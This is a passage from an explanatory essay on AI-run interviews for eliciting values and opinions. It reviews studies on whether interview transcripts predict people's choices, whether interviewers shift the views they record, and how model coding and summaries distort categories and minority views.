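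The auditing model knew the right answers when it made these judgments, which can affect what it counts as evidence. It found evidence for 63 percent of a sample of correct predictions and 15 percent of the wrong ones. Su and colleagues therefore ran a second audit in which the model saw only the transcript and the dilemma. It found relevant material in about half of the 782 combinations of person and dilemma, but most of it was weak. The person said something explicit about that kind of situation in only nine combinations. When there was relevant material, the option it favored matched the person's answer 35 percent of the time, while the most popular answer matched 48 percent of the time.

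The transcripts did contain information about the participants. Given two guesses at each person's Myers-Briggs personality type, GPT-5 succeeded 33 percent of the time without the adaptive probes and 54 percent with them. Su and colleagues conclude that interviews like theirs reveal traits but not "decision policies", the rules a person follows when two obligations conflict. The personality result is weaker support for this than it looks, because people chose their own types, some named two, and predictions of the Big Five, a more established set of personality traits, hardly improved.

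The comparison of adaptive and fixed probes has limits too. People answered the fixed probes after the dilemmas, so the dilemmas may have influenced their answers, possibly making their choices easier to predict. But the fixed probes also produced about a quarter less text, which could have put them at a disadvantage. Models did all the auditing, and no person checked their labels, though a second model from another company mostly agreed with the first.

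Deng and colleagues reached a similar result with more people and a very different kind of choice. They built a "digital twin" of each participant, which is a model that is given the person's answers and responds in that person's place. The twins rated two mailings and two commercials from a window company on five-point scales, and ranked some of its advertising claims. Each rating scored 1 if it matched the person's exactly and 0.75 if it was off by one point. Twins based on adaptive interviews averaged 0.743, and twins based on fixed questions averaged 0.742. The two kinds of twins also came equally close to the participants' own rankings.

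Twins given only basic facts such as age, income and household type scored 0.731 and 0.726 in the same two groups. The other answers therefore reduced the average error by only about a twentieth of a point. Even that gain may not come entirely from the interviews, since the fuller twins were also given people's answers to questionnaires about price-consciousness and other shopping habits. Showing the twin how the person had reacted to one other mailing or commercial helped considerably more, raising the score to 0.787.

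Some interviews do predict what people say or do later. Deng and colleagues describe a study by Park and colleagues in which a model interviewed more than 1,000 Americans for two hours each. Twins built from those interviews predicted people's answers to a large social survey, personality tests and economic games better than twins built from demographics alone. But the interviews covered many of the same subjects as the tests, including politics and values, and the study did not compare the interviews with fixed questions. Geiecke and Jaravel report that Chopra and Haaland found that what people said in interviews about the stock market predicted their choices in a survey eight months later.

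Whether an interview helps predict a later choice seems to depend on whether the two concern the same subject. An interview about stocks can help predict decisions about stocks, but one about personality is little help in predicting whether someone would lie to protect a friend. Deng and colleagues likewise attribute the gains from interviews to what researchers ask about rather than how adaptively they ask it.

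### Why a poor prediction does not refute the interview

If GPT-5 had to predict from the warehouse worker's transcript whether she would report a colleague who leaves early every Friday, what she said about being left alone and about picking up her kids might not settle the question. She might keep quiet because she would want others to leave her alone, or report him because finishing his work makes her late to pick up her kids. The transcript can describe her values accurately without showing which of them matters more to her in this situation, so the model could still guess wrong.

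The finding that 85 percent of errors had no discriminating evidence fits this explanation. It suggests that the interviews lacked information about the choice, not that they gave a false account of the person. The remedy would then be questions closer to the decision rather than a less leading interviewer. Su and colleagues suggest short scenarios that force a trade-off, and questions about what people have done instead of what they believe in. Their fixed probes already did this to some extent without improving accuracy, so the scenarios would probably have to be much closer to the final choice.

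Errors can also come from the model making the prediction. Deng and colleagues tested this by giving some twins the person's own explanation of their reaction to the same advertisement, and the ratings still scored only 0.815. The twins tended to reason more carefully than the people they stood in for, who often reacted to whatever caught their eye, and a better interview would not correct that.

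The audit also found that when a transcript did contain relevant material, following it led to the person's actual choice only 35 percent of the time, compared with 25 to 33 percent for blind guessing. The material may have been too general to be much use, people may have described themselves as they would like to be, or the interviewer's probes may have given too much weight to one side of them. The study cannot distinguish these explanations, so it does not rule out that the interviews misstated people's values.

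How much the mismatch matters depends on one's view of values. On the held view, a value should appear in both the interview and the dilemma if both concern it. On the constructed view, the dilemma is another elicitation procedure with its own framing. Slovic's preference reversals did not show that people's choices reflected their real preferences any more than their prices did. Similarly, a worker who praises honesty in an interview and protects her colleague in a dilemma may have answered two different questions sincerely.

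People also fail to live up to their values. A father may think he should be more patient with his children and still lose his temper every evening. His behavior better predicts what he will do tomorrow evening, but he would probably want a value specification, or an AI system meant to advise him, to follow what he said. Predictive accuracy matters much more for an AI agent that acts on his behalf without asking, and Su and colleagues advise against using an interview as the basis for delegating such choices.

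Accurate predictions would not prove that an interview had revealed a person's values. The most accurate predictor in the study was the most popular answer, which contains no information about the individual. An interviewer could even improve its predictions by influencing people. If it persuaded the worker that independence mattered to her above everything else, and she chose accordingly the next day, the transcript would look accurate.

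## Whether the interview changes the views it records

Suppose the warehouse worker says at the end of an interview that independence matters more to her than anything else about her job. Her transcript cannot show whether she would have said so before the interview. To find out whether interviews change people's views, researchers have to put the same question to similar people who were not interviewed.

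Austin, Hohe and colleagues did this with 2,243 Americans in December 2024 (*An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys*, 2025). *Public Opinion Quarterly* published the study in 2026, but the figures below come from the June 2025 draft. The survey asked about immigration and tariffs rather than values such as independence, so the results apply to interviews about values only if people form both kinds of answer in much the same way.

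### Five versions of one survey

One closed question asked how much people agreed that there should be a way for undocumented immigrants to stay in the United States legally "if certain requirements are met". The other asked whether higher tariffs would be good or bad for the country. Each had seven answer options. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of five groups:

| Group | What people did on each issue |
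|---|---|
| Closed only | Answered the closed question |
| Fixed "why" | Answered the closed question, then "Why do you hold this position on this issue?" |
| AI afterwards | Answered the closed question, then had an AI interview |
| AI first | Answered an open question, had an AI interview, then answered the closed question |
| AI only | Answered an open question, then had an AI interview |

Everyone then answered questions about their personality and interest in politics, followed by both closed questions. Four of the groups were answering the closed questions for the second time. The median survey length ranged from under 7 minutes in the closed-only group to 14.5 minutes in the AI-first group, so the second answers came minutes after the first.

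The interviewing model was prompted to find out people's specific reasons for their opinions and to pay attention to wording, tone and emotion. It could ask at most three follow-up questions, one at a time. It was not allowed to ask leading questions or put words in people's mouths, but it was also told to assess whether people were "open to counter-arguments that might change their thinking".

An interviewer can't easily assess how open someone is to changing their mind without influencing the answer. "Is there anything that would change your mind?" suggests that there may be good arguments on the other side, even though it contains none. One person might soften an opinion to seem reasonable, while another might defend it more firmly because the question feels like a challenge.

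The researchers used GPT-4o to check the interviews against the prompt. It found violations in about half of them, nearly always because the interviewer had asked two questions at once. It flagged the interviewer for pushing back against an opinion in about 5 percent of interviews and for correcting the respondent in about 6 percent. On closer reading, the researchers thought even these figures might be too high.

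Four participants complained that the interviewer was biased or pushed back, but the researchers found no support for the complaints in the transcripts. One of the four, in the AI-only group, at first accepted legal status for undocumented immigrants "depending on the requirements". The interviewer asked which requirements, why they mattered, and what the participant meant by "too many mistakes". The participant answered only "crimes". The interviewer then asked about "the correlation you see between crime rates and undocumented immigrants", and after one more question the participant was writing about murders and public money.

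The participant thought the interviewer leaned toward the Democrats, though that is hard to see in these questions. But the interviewer did assume that the participant saw a correlation, and it asked five follow-up questions instead of three. Without arguing for anything, it led the participant, who had started with a conditional yes, to dwell on reasons for saying no. The participant may have had those reasons in mind all along, but they would have been thinking about murder if they had answered a closed question at that moment.

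### What changed in the answers

People in the AI groups did write more than twice as much as people in the fixed "why" group, about 70 more words on immigration and 57 more on tariffs. They also gave more reasons, on average 0.75 more on immigration and 0.63 more on tariffs. A model counted these reasons using categories drawn from the AI-afterwards group, so there may have been no category for a reason that only people in the fixed "why" group gave.

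People who were interviewed before answering the closed question were also more favorable to letting undocumented immigrants stay. Their answers were 0.35 points higher on the seven-point scale (95 percent interval 0.13 to 0.57), a little under a fifth of a standard deviation. The researchers found no such effect on views about tariffs.

Besides having the interview, the AI-first group read an introduction before the closed question that described them as having "discussed this and thought it through" and asked them to sum up their thoughts. This wording invites people to answer as if they had reflected, whether or not they have. Comparing them with the AI-only group is one way to check the introduction's effect, because that group had the same kind of interview but answered the closed question at the end without the introduction.

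The wording of the immigration question may also explain why only immigration answers shifted. People can agree that immigrants should be able to stay "if certain requirements are met" without knowing what the requirements are, while the tariff question has no such condition. In two of the published interviews, the model asked what requirements the person had in mind. Someone who has just listed a clean record and steady work may read the closed question as being about those requirements, and agree more readily. The interview would then have changed how people understood the question more than it changed their opinion of immigration.

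The tariff result is also less certain because 16 percent of the AI-first group did not complete that part of the survey, compared with 3 percent of the closed-only group. The researchers attribute the difference to a "next" button that appeared before some people had finished their conversation.

Austin and colleagues then checked whether people changed their answer when they saw the closed question again. Some people did even in the closed-only group, so the table shows the increase over that group. The last two rows show how much further from the midpoint people's answers moved.

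| Increase over the closed-only group | Immigration | Tariffs |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer, fixed "why" | 6 points | 3 points |
| Changed their answer, AI afterwards | 13 points | 8 points |
| Extremity, fixed "why" | 0.057 | 0.024 |
| Extremity, AI afterwards | 0.064 | 0.045 |

If the options are numbered from 1 to 7, the change in a person's extremity is

|second answer − 4| − |first answer − 4|.

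Someone who goes from "agree" to "strongly agree" scores 1, and someone who goes the other way scores −1. An average increase of 0.064 is therefore a net movement of about six steps away from the middle for every hundred people. If each of the 13 extra people per hundred who changed their immigration answer had moved by one option, about ten would have moved away from the middle and three toward it. The researchers call this increase polarization, but it could come mostly from supporters becoming firmer rather than from supporters and opponents moving apart equally.

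These results went against the researchers' expectations. When they registered the study, they predicted that people who justified their answers would be more likely to repeat them, and that asking people about other arguments would make them less extreme. They also describe the study as largely exploratory, so the rise in extremity needs replication more than a confirmed prediction would.

The longer survey may have made people careless the second time, which could explain why more of them changed their answers but does not easily explain the direction of the changes. Anyone who had already chosen an extreme option could only move toward the middle, so careless answering should have made the group look more moderate.

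### The effect of a single "why"

The fixed "why" group is the most useful comparison because its members gave reasons without an interviewer adapting questions to them. Their answers moved in the same direction as those of the people who had an AI interview. On immigration, their answers became more extreme by 0.057, only 0.007 less than in the AI-afterwards group.

The study offers little evidence that adaptive questions make people more extreme than one fixed question does. Although the estimates for the fixed question were not clearly different from zero, the intervals around them and the AI interview's estimates are about 17 times as wide as the gap between the two on immigration, and several times as wide on tariffs. Ohio State University, where several of the researchers work, left this comparison out of its summary, *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions*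 (2025). The summary gives the increases in extremity after the AI interviews and describes the interview as actively shaping the opinions it measured.

The evidence is better that the AI interview made people more likely to change their answers at all. The share who did so was 7 percentage points higher than in the fixed "why" group on immigration and 5 points higher on tariffs. Judging by the intervals, neither difference is likely to be due to chance. The fixed question alone produced between a third and a half of the total effect.

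The rest could come from the adaptive wording or from the amount of questioning. The interviewer could ask three follow-ups, often put two questions in one message, and got people to write more than twice as much. Separating these explanations would require another group that was asked several fixed follow-ups, such as "Can you say more about that?", "What else matters to you here?" and "What would someone who disagrees say?" If that group changed its answers as often as people in the AI interviews, the effect would come from thinking and writing about the issue for longer.

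Research on persuasion gives some reason to expect this. Argyle et al. (2025) had GPT-4 use various approaches to try to change Americans' positions on immigration and schools. *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026), a press account of what appears to be the same study, reports that customized messages and deep conversations worked no better than a single basic argument. In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, Walter compared a chatbot, human persuaders and a static text on immigration policy, and each brought people about 10 percentage points closer to moderate positions. The comparison with the interviewer is loose because these chatbots were trying to change people's minds and the interviewer was not. Still, adapting the conversation to each person seems to have added little in either study.

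### The case for contamination

If the interview changes a view people already held, it contaminates the measurement. A survey researcher studying Americans' views on immigration wants to know what they think before a chatbot questions them about it, since most Americans will never have that conversation.

Giving reasons can be enough to cause this problem. In 1991 the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had students taste five strawberry jams that experts for the magazine *Consumer Reports* had ranked from best to nearly worst. Some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating it. The ratings of students who only tasted the jams agreed fairly well with the experts' (an average correlation of 0.55), but the correlation was only 0.11 for students who wrote down their reasons.

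Wilson and Schooler's explanation was that people don't fully know why they like something. When someone asks them, they come up with reasons that seem plausible and are easy to put into words, such as how chunky the jam is, and then adjust their opinion to fit, even if chunkiness had little to do with their first reaction. In a second experiment, on college courses, students who analyzed their reasons also made choices that agreed less with expert opinion.

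The warehouse worker could have the same difficulty. If the interviewer asks why she likes to be left alone, she might say that she gets more done that way, because that is easy to say and sounds respectable. The real reason might be that one supervisor makes her feel stupid, which she would find harder to explain to a chatbot. After three questions about productivity, she might choose "important work" from the card, even though she would have chosen something else that morning.

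An interviewer can also change an answer without making the person think. *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* showed that people accept most of the categories a model proposes for their answers. If the interviewer asks "So what you value is independence?", a person may say yes to be polite, then choose independence again later to avoid contradicting herself. This is a greater danger in interviews with a lot of paraphrase than in the study by Austin and colleagues, where the interviewer was instructed not to put words in people's mouths.

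The interview may also have led people to bring their answers into line with their party. When it came first, Democrats moved further than others toward supporting legal status for immigrants and opposing tariffs, possibly because the conversation reminded them which party they supported. But this result may be due to chance. The researchers made 588 comparisons between groups of people, and 22 had intervals that excluded zero, fewer than the 29 or so that chance alone would produce.

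The jam experiment is weaker evidence against interviews about values than it first appears. Wilson and Schooler used the experts' ranking as a standard, so they could say that the students' judgments got worse, but there is no expert ranking of what the worker should want from her job. A person also needs no reason to enjoy a jam, whereas someone who supports a tariff but cannot say why may not have much of an opinion yet.

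### The case for a more considered view

Political theorists who study deliberation would be less troubled by the changes, because they generally value opinions people have thought about over ones they give on the spot. In a deliberative poll, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, a random sample of citizens answers a questionnaire, reads balanced briefing material, discusses it in groups, questions experts and then answers again. The organizers expect some answers to change and treat the second set as a better guide to what the public would want if it had considered the issue properly.

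A private interview may change people's views even though it involves no discussion with other citizens. The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2000 that much of deliberation happens inside people's heads, as they imagine other points of view. He and Simon Niemeyer later studied an Australian citizens' jury that considered the future of a road through a rainforest. The jurors' views changed more while they were gathering information and thinking about it than during the formal discussion that followed. Austin and colleagues use Goodin's phrase "deliberation within" to describe what their interviews may have prompted.

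This would fit the constructed view of values, on which the worker partly forms her answer as she gives it. If she has never thought about why she likes being left alone, her answer before the interview is less thought out than her answer afterwards, not purer. The two answers can differ without either being false, and the second may be more useful to someone deciding how to run the warehouse.

However, the interviews lacked most of what makes deliberation attractive. People got no balanced information and heard nobody who disagreed with them. They mainly had to explain an opinion they had already given, which, as the researchers point out, gives people room to look for support for what they already think. One would expect people's views to become more extreme after they spend several minutes building a case for their own side.

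Other experiments suggest that opposing arguments have the opposite effect. In *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, Hruschka and Appel (2026) assigned people to one of three chatbots. One argued firmly against their position, another argued against it but also asked questions and accepted different views, and the third talked about something unrelated. People who received counterarguments had less extreme views afterward than those who had the unrelated chat. People who talked to the more accepting bot also felt warmer toward those who disagreed with them and were more willing to recognize the limits of their knowledge.

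An interviewer that supplies arguments sounds closer to deliberation, but it also tells people what to consider, since it has to choose which arguments to present. If it supplies none, people are left with their own. Researchers who want a considered answer would have to publish the arguments their interviewer used, as the organizers of a deliberative poll can publish their briefing material.

The disagreement between the two readings is easier to see in people without a clear opinion. Among those who were neutral on tariffs, people in the fixed "why" group were more likely to write that they didn't know enough to judge, while those who talked to the AI tended to take more definite positions. A deliberative theorist could say that the interview helped them make up their minds. But it could also be an example of the kind of elicitation Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein warned about in 1980,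 which makes opinions look clearer than they are.

The questions did not change everyone's views. On tariffs, the participant who had talked about crime was willing to "see how it works out." The interviewer asked what they were uncertain about and then what could shape their opinion in the future. They answered, "Not sure," a view that a questionnaire with a "don't know" option would have recorded more quickly.

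### Evidence that would separate the two readings

The most obvious test is to ask people again several weeks later. If the AI-first group were still more favorable to letting immigrants stay, the interview would have done more than briefly bring certain thoughts to mind. If the difference had disappeared, the contamination reading would be more plausible. A lasting change would not rule out that reading, though, because people can remember a misleading conversation and stay persuaded by it.

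Another test is to vary the interviewer. People who think an issue through for themselves should reach much the same answers whichever company's model interviews them, as long as the models follow the same agenda and avoid leading questions. If the average answers differ, at least one model is steering people. Similar answers would be weaker evidence that neither is, because models trained on much the same material may share a tendency, such as asking everyone what requirements immigrants should meet.

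This test would need a fairly large sample. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference d between two interviewers, researchers need about

16 × (s / d)²

people per interviewer, where s is the standard deviation of the answers. On the immigration question s was 1.94. Detecting a difference of 0.35 would take about 490 people for each model, and detecting half that difference would take nearly 2,000. Only a few human interviewers could handle that many conversations in a week, but for a language model the main expense is paying the participants. Austin and colleagues put the cost of the model at less than a cent per interview.

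Researchers could also show every participant the best arguments on both sides after the interview and see whether their views change. A considered view should change less than one based on whatever the interviewer happened to bring up. But people may also stick to a view out of stubbornness because they have just defended it. Asking them to state the opposing case fairly would help tell the difference, since people who have thought about an issue should be better able to do this than people who are only being stubborn.

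For values, it also makes sense to ask the person. A researcher could show the worker her answers from before and after the interview, and ask which she stands by and why. She may prefer the later answer just because she remembers giving it, so it would be better to wait a few weeks and not tell her which came first. If she then rejects the answer she gave after the interview, that answer is hard to defend as her considered view.

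All of these tests need a record of people's views separate from the interview, which most interview studies do not collect. Anthropic's December interviews went straight from the greeting to the first open question, so nobody can tell whether people's hopes for AI changed during the interview. *Public Opinion in the Age of AI*, a preprint from July 2026, warns more generally that AI can blur the distinction between measuring opinion and manufacturing it.

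Adding a closed question at the start would help, but it would also affect the interview. In the study by Austin and colleagues, people who had already answered the closed question on tariffs wrote less when the AI interviewed them about tariffs. Supporters of tariffs in that group were more likely to talk about domestic production, while supporters who had the interview first were more likely to talk about protecting jobs. A researcher can ask only a random part of the sample the closed question first and compare their transcripts with the rest.

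## How transcripts become categories and percentages

The warehouse worker's transcript covers being left alone, her pay and picking up her kids. Before it can count toward a figure such as "19 percent want more independence at work", a researcher has to draw up categories, assign the transcript to one or more of them, count the assignments, and choose quotations to print beside the numbers. She sees none of these steps, so she cannot object to them as she could to a badly worded question.

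Anthropic's December 2025 study is a useful case because the company published its categories with short definitions and examples. Anthropic used Claude for much of the work. It built classifiers, which were versions of Claude instructed to sort each conversation, and also used Claude to pick out quotations.

### One label or several

Anthropic gave each person one primary hope. About 1 percent had none, and the rest divided as follows:

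| Main hope for AI | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Professional excellence | 18.8% |
| Personal transformation | 13.7% |
| Life management | 13.5% |
| Time freedom | 11.1% |
| Financial independence | 9.7% |
| Societal transformation | 9.4% |
| Entrepreneurship | 8.7% |
| Learning and growth | 8.4% |
| Creative expression | 5.6% |

One person could get several labels for concerns, because people tended to describe more than one. They named 2.3 on average, and the shares for the 13 main concerns add up to about 194 percent. The percentages for concerns are therefore not comparable with those for hopes. People counted toward the 21.9 percent worried about losing autonomy if they mentioned it at all, but they counted as hoping for professional excellence only if they wanted that more than anything else.

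People can also have several hopes. The developer who published *anthropic research subject #80,508* began by asking for help with five things. Anthropic counted similar topics in two ways, which shows the effect of allowing only one label. When it gave each person one label for what AI had already done for them, 9.9 percent were labeled as learning and 6.1 percent as emotional support. When it counted everyone who discussed these benefits from experience anywhere in the interview, the shares were 30 and 13 percent. The second count is a little broader, since it includes people who had watched others benefit, but most of the gap probably comes from the one-label limit.

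Merging categories can also change which answer is most common. Anthropic says that roughly a third of the hopes are about making room for life, with more time, money or mental bandwidth, and another quarter are about better work. The published shares fit this if the first group combines life management, time freedom and financial independence (34.3 percent) and the second combines professional excellence and entrepreneurship (27.5 percent). The most common hope is then better work when the answers are divided into nine categories, but more room for life when they are merged into the broader groups. Both descriptions are accurate, so a claim about what people want most depends partly on how finely the researcher divides the answers.

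A list can also lack a category that fits an answer. Anthropic illustrates the hope for time freedom with a software engineer in Mexico who can now leave work on time and pick up the kids. It uses a similar answer, from a software engineer in Japan who left work on time and picked up a daughter from daycare, to illustrate productivity. The second example comes from the classification of what AI had already done for people, which has no category for time with family. The engineer in Japan never saw that list, but it limited the result much as the card in Schuman and Presser's job question limited people's answers.

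### The first answer or the last

Some participants gave one answer when the interviewer asked for their wish and another when it asked about the hope behind the wish. Anthropic wrote that the wish to have AI handle e-mail "became, in actuality", a wish for family time. "In actuality" implies that the later answer is the real one. But a person can want both help with e-mail and more time with family, and the interviewer's follow-up question had asked for a larger goal.

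A coder who can use only one label has to decide which answer to base it on. According to Anthropic's chart caption, Claude classified hopes from answers to the wish question. But the text reports that 11 percent saw productivity as "ultimately" a way to free up time, which suggests that replies to the follow-up also counted.

The following example is invented. Suppose 100 people give a first answer and then a second one after the interviewer asks what lies behind it:

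- 14 talk about doing better work both times.
- 12 start with better work and then say they want more time with their families.
- 7 talk about free time both times.
- 1 starts with free time and then says it would go into better work.
- 66 want something else both times.

Three reasonable rules give different results:

| Rule (invented data) | Professional excellence | Time freedom |
|---|---|---|
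| Count the first answer | 26% | 8% |
| Count the last answer | 15% | 19% |
| Count every answer | 27% | 20% |

In the example, counting first answers makes work more than three times as common as free time, while counting last answers makes free time more common. The difference comes from the choice of which answer to count, since nobody lied or changed their mind and the coder made no mistakes.

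In the actual study, professional excellence led time freedom by 7.7 percentage points. Moving a little under 4 percent of participants, about 3,100 people, from the first category to the second would have reversed their order. Anthropic says "many" people turned from productivity to other priorities, so a shift of this size is plausible, but the published shares do not show how many did.

People have had longer to think by their last answer, but that answer depends on when the interviewer stops. Someone who wants to be better at her job may say that this would lead to a promotion, that a promotion would bring more money, and that the money would pay for her children's education. All of these answers can be true, but a study that asked one more follow-up question would find less interest in work and more in family. The first answer can be too hasty, because people may name whatever tool they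 were using that morning.

Categorizing an interview is even harder when the second answer is a metaphor. The developer in *anthropic research subject #80,508* first mentioned organizing and planning, which fits life management, and side projects, which could fit professional excellence. After one follow-up question, he said he wanted to be the conductor of a symphony, which could reasonably be put under creative expression. His concerns are also hard to categorize, because he ended with a story about a harmful chatbot that a classifier would have missed if it read only his answer to the concerns question.

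### Coding subjects that nobody asked about

In April 2026 Anthropic published a second analysis of the same interviews, *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI*. The interviewer had not asked directly about most of its variables, such as occupation, career stage and who benefits when AI makes people more productive. Claude inferred them from whatever people had said.

Many transcripts did not contain enough information to assign every category. Claude could infer a career stage for about half of the participants and a beneficiary of the productivity gains for about a quarter. For 42 percent, it found no clear sign of how AI had affected their productivity. Most of those who named a beneficiary named themselves, but only a minority happened to bring the subject up. The warehouse worker might think her employer gets all the benefit and never have a reason to say so in an interview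 about her hopes.

The meaning of an average rating also depends on how the scale is labeled. Claude rated productivity from 1 to 7, and the average was 5.1. On this scale, 1 meant less productive, 2 meant no change, and 3 to 7 meant increasingly large gains, so even a rating at the midpoint, 4, meant that AI had helped. On Anthropic's scale for changes in speed, 4 meant no change, so a reader who assumed the two scales worked the same way would misread the productivity average.

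Anthropic acknowledges that the inferences could be wrong and that its measures reflect what people happen to mention. It recommends confirming the results with surveys that ask directly. The gap on job loss between the interviews and Anthropic's poll of Americans suggests that such surveys could give quite different figures.

### Summaries that misjudge how common a reason is

A researcher can skip individual coding by giving a model all the transcripts and asking it to summarize the main reasons people gave and rate how common each one was. Austin and colleagues tested this on their interviews about immigration and tariffs. In a second step, they had the model label individual comments using categories from its summaries, and then counted the labels.

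The table shows one randomly chosen summary of why people supported letting undocumented immigrants stay, with the share who gave each reason according to the count.

| Reason | Model's rating | Share in the count |
|---|---|---|
| Economic contribution | High | 43.7% |
| Family and humanitarian concerns | High | 13.5% |
| Lack of a criminal record | Medium | 48.6% |
| Moral and ethical considerations | Medium | 30.3% |
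| Long-term residence | Medium | 14.1% |
| Cultural and workforce diversity | Medium | 6.7% |
| A better legalization process | Low | 13.8% |
| Security vetting | Low | Not used |

The model rated the most common reason "medium." It rated family concerns "high" and a better legalization process "low," although the two were about equally common. Someone who read only the summary might tell a politician that supporters mainly think about keeping families together, even though more than three times as many mentioned criminal records.

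The list of reasons also changed between repeated runs, ranging from 1 to 16 items with a median of 7. In the run shown here, the model never labeled a comment "security vetting" because that reason overlapped so much with "no criminal record."

The model did much better when it dealt with one comment at a time. The researchers checked a sample of 300 labels and found 4 that were clearly wrong and 16 that were doubtful. This is good evidence that the labels the model assigned were mostly right. The check is weaker evidence about labels the model missed, so the shares in the table could still be too low. But missed labels would not easily explain the large differences in the ratings. The practical lesson is to have a model label each transcript and use ordinary software to count the labels.

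### Errors that favor one value or one group

Labeling a reason such as "no criminal record" is easier than deciding what a person values. In *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?*, Kostina, Dikaiakos and colleagues (2026) tested models on the harder task, using 12 two-hour interviews with people in China about their hopes, anxieties and families. Six experts, including anthropologists and economists, named the most prominent values in each interview. They chose from the ten broad types in psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values, such as security, achievement and benevolence. The researchers took the top three for each interview by majority vote, then asked four openly available models to identify the top three from English translations.

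The experts often disagreed. Their agreement was 0.389 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. If a coder and the majority each name three values, the main score is simply

(values in common) / 3.

When the researchers compared each expert's three values with those chosen by the other experts, an average of 58 percent matched, or about 1.7 of the three. The best model, Qwen3, averaged 57 percent, while picking three values at random would give 30 percent. Qwen3 was worse at putting the values in order, scoring 37 on a ranking measure compared with 52 for the experts.

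The best model chose values about as well as a typical expert, but all four models assigned Security much more often than the experts did. This matters more than the average score suggests because, like an interviewer's steady preference for one kind of remark, it does not average out over many interviews. Combining several models' answers raised the scores by 6 to 11 points, but it would not remove a tendency they all have. If the models always classify the warehouse worker's remark that the money isn't great as Security, that remark may displace her wish to be left alone. Kostina and colleagues leave open whether the models were biased or had noticed something the experts overlooked.

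The models' average scores ranged from 41 to 49 percent, depending on the coding prompt and on whether they read the whole interview at once or in parts. One instruction was to stay completely objective because no value is good or bad. Adding it to a prompt with some background on the interviewee slightly lowered the score when models read whole transcripts and slightly raised it when they read parts. These differences are tentative because the test used only 12 interviews and fairly small models. Larger models may code values better.

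Errors can also depend on who is speaking. In *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2023) used 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts about their hopes for their eldest child. Trained sociologists had coded 789 of the interviews, distinguishing concrete ambitions, such as wanting a child to become a doctor, from aspirations, such as wanting the child to live with dignity. ChatGPT and two versions of Llama 2 then coded the same material using detailed instructions and examples.

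The models' errors were not random with respect to the characteristics of the people interviewed. An invented example shows why this is worse than ordinary inaccuracy. Suppose 30 percent of refugees and 30 percent of hosts mention dignity, but a model recognizes it in 60 percent of the refugees who do and 90 percent of the hosts. If it makes no other errors, the measured shares are

0.30 × 0.60 = 18% and 0.30 × 0.90 = 27%.

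A researcher would report a 9-point difference between groups that do not differ, and interviewing more people would make the false result look more certain. Ashwin and colleagues found that analyses based on the models' codes could differ greatly from those based on the experts' codes. Small models trained on the experts' codes were more accurate and less biased.

The language models in that test are more than three years old, and current ones may do much better. But checking whether errors differ between groups still requires a sample that people have coded carefully. This matters for a study in 70 languages that compares regions. For example, Anthropic reports that 18 percent of participants in Sub-Saharan Africa had no concerns about AI, compared with 8 percent in North America. The comparison is sound only if Claude recognized concerns equally well in both regions.

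### Minority views and the choice of quotations

A summary has limited space, so rare opinions are the most likely to be left out. In the largest of the recent tests, *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), 3,000 Americans wrote opinions on ten questions about technology, social media and public policy. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Opus, summarized sets of these opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion, then rated how well a summary represented it. The researchers trained a small model on these ratings and used it to evaluate summaries by 18 models.

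They found that the summaries tended to under-represent minority positions and that the order of the opinions in the input affected the results. This finding is somewhat tentative because it relies on the trained model, whose scores had a correlation of only about 0.48 with people's ratings. General-purpose models were worse judges, with correlations no higher than 0.4, so asking a chatbot whether its own summary was fair to everyone is a weak check. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, a position paper from September 2026, still treats the representation of minority views as an unsolved problem.

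Voting theory offers one way to decide how much space a rare opinion should get. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) discusses justified representation, a rule under which every large enough group of like-minded people must have at least one opinion they approve of in the selection. With n people and k places, a group is usually large enough if it has at least n/k members, so a report with 20 quotations would have to include one for any like-minded group that makes up at least 5 percent of participants. The 6.7 percent of Anthropic's participants who raised existential risk would qualify if they agreed on a quotation, but the 4 percent who raised environmental costs would also need the report to have at least 25 quotations.

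Choosing quotations this way keeps the published words the participants' own. But someone has to find out which quotations people would approve of, either by asking them or by having a model guess.

Anthropic printed an example for each main category, so existential risk got as much space as unreliability, even though four times as many people mentioned unreliability. This ensures that small groups are represented if their concern has its own main category, but concerns such as bias, copyright and harm to children appear only as percentages.

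A quotation can also leave out how the interviewer obtained it. Anthropic follows its claim about e-mail and family with two examples. A worker in Colombia says that AI makes work more efficient and then, after an ellipsis, that it allowed time "to cook with my mother instead of finishing tasks". A freelancer in Japan wants to spend less brain power on clients and, after another ellipsis, to read more books. Neither mentions e-mail, and only one mentions family. Readers cannot tell whether the ellipses replace a few words or a question from the interviewer. They would need to know this to judge whether the freelancer's wish to read more was spontaneous.

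### Machine coding and human readers

Cotter, De and Kumar (2026), in *Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI’s Contributions*, argue that tools like Anthropic's can produce qualitative data but cannot carry out qualitative inquiry. In their view, a researcher's background affects what she asks, which topics she pursues and how she interprets the answers, and good researchers reflect on this and disclose it. A model has no life history to disclose, but its training data can give it a point of view. Cotter, De and Kumar also object that Anthropic did not specify the prompts or hypotheses behind its follow-up questions.

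Their argument is strongest when a category requires interpretation, as in the e-mail example. A researcher with small children might be quick to interpret a complaint about the inbox as a wish for family time, and she could warn readers of that. A classifier has no life history to disclose, but researchers can still publish its instructions, the category definitions and its mistakes on a test sample. Outsiders would learn more about the coding from these than from a paragraph about someone's background.

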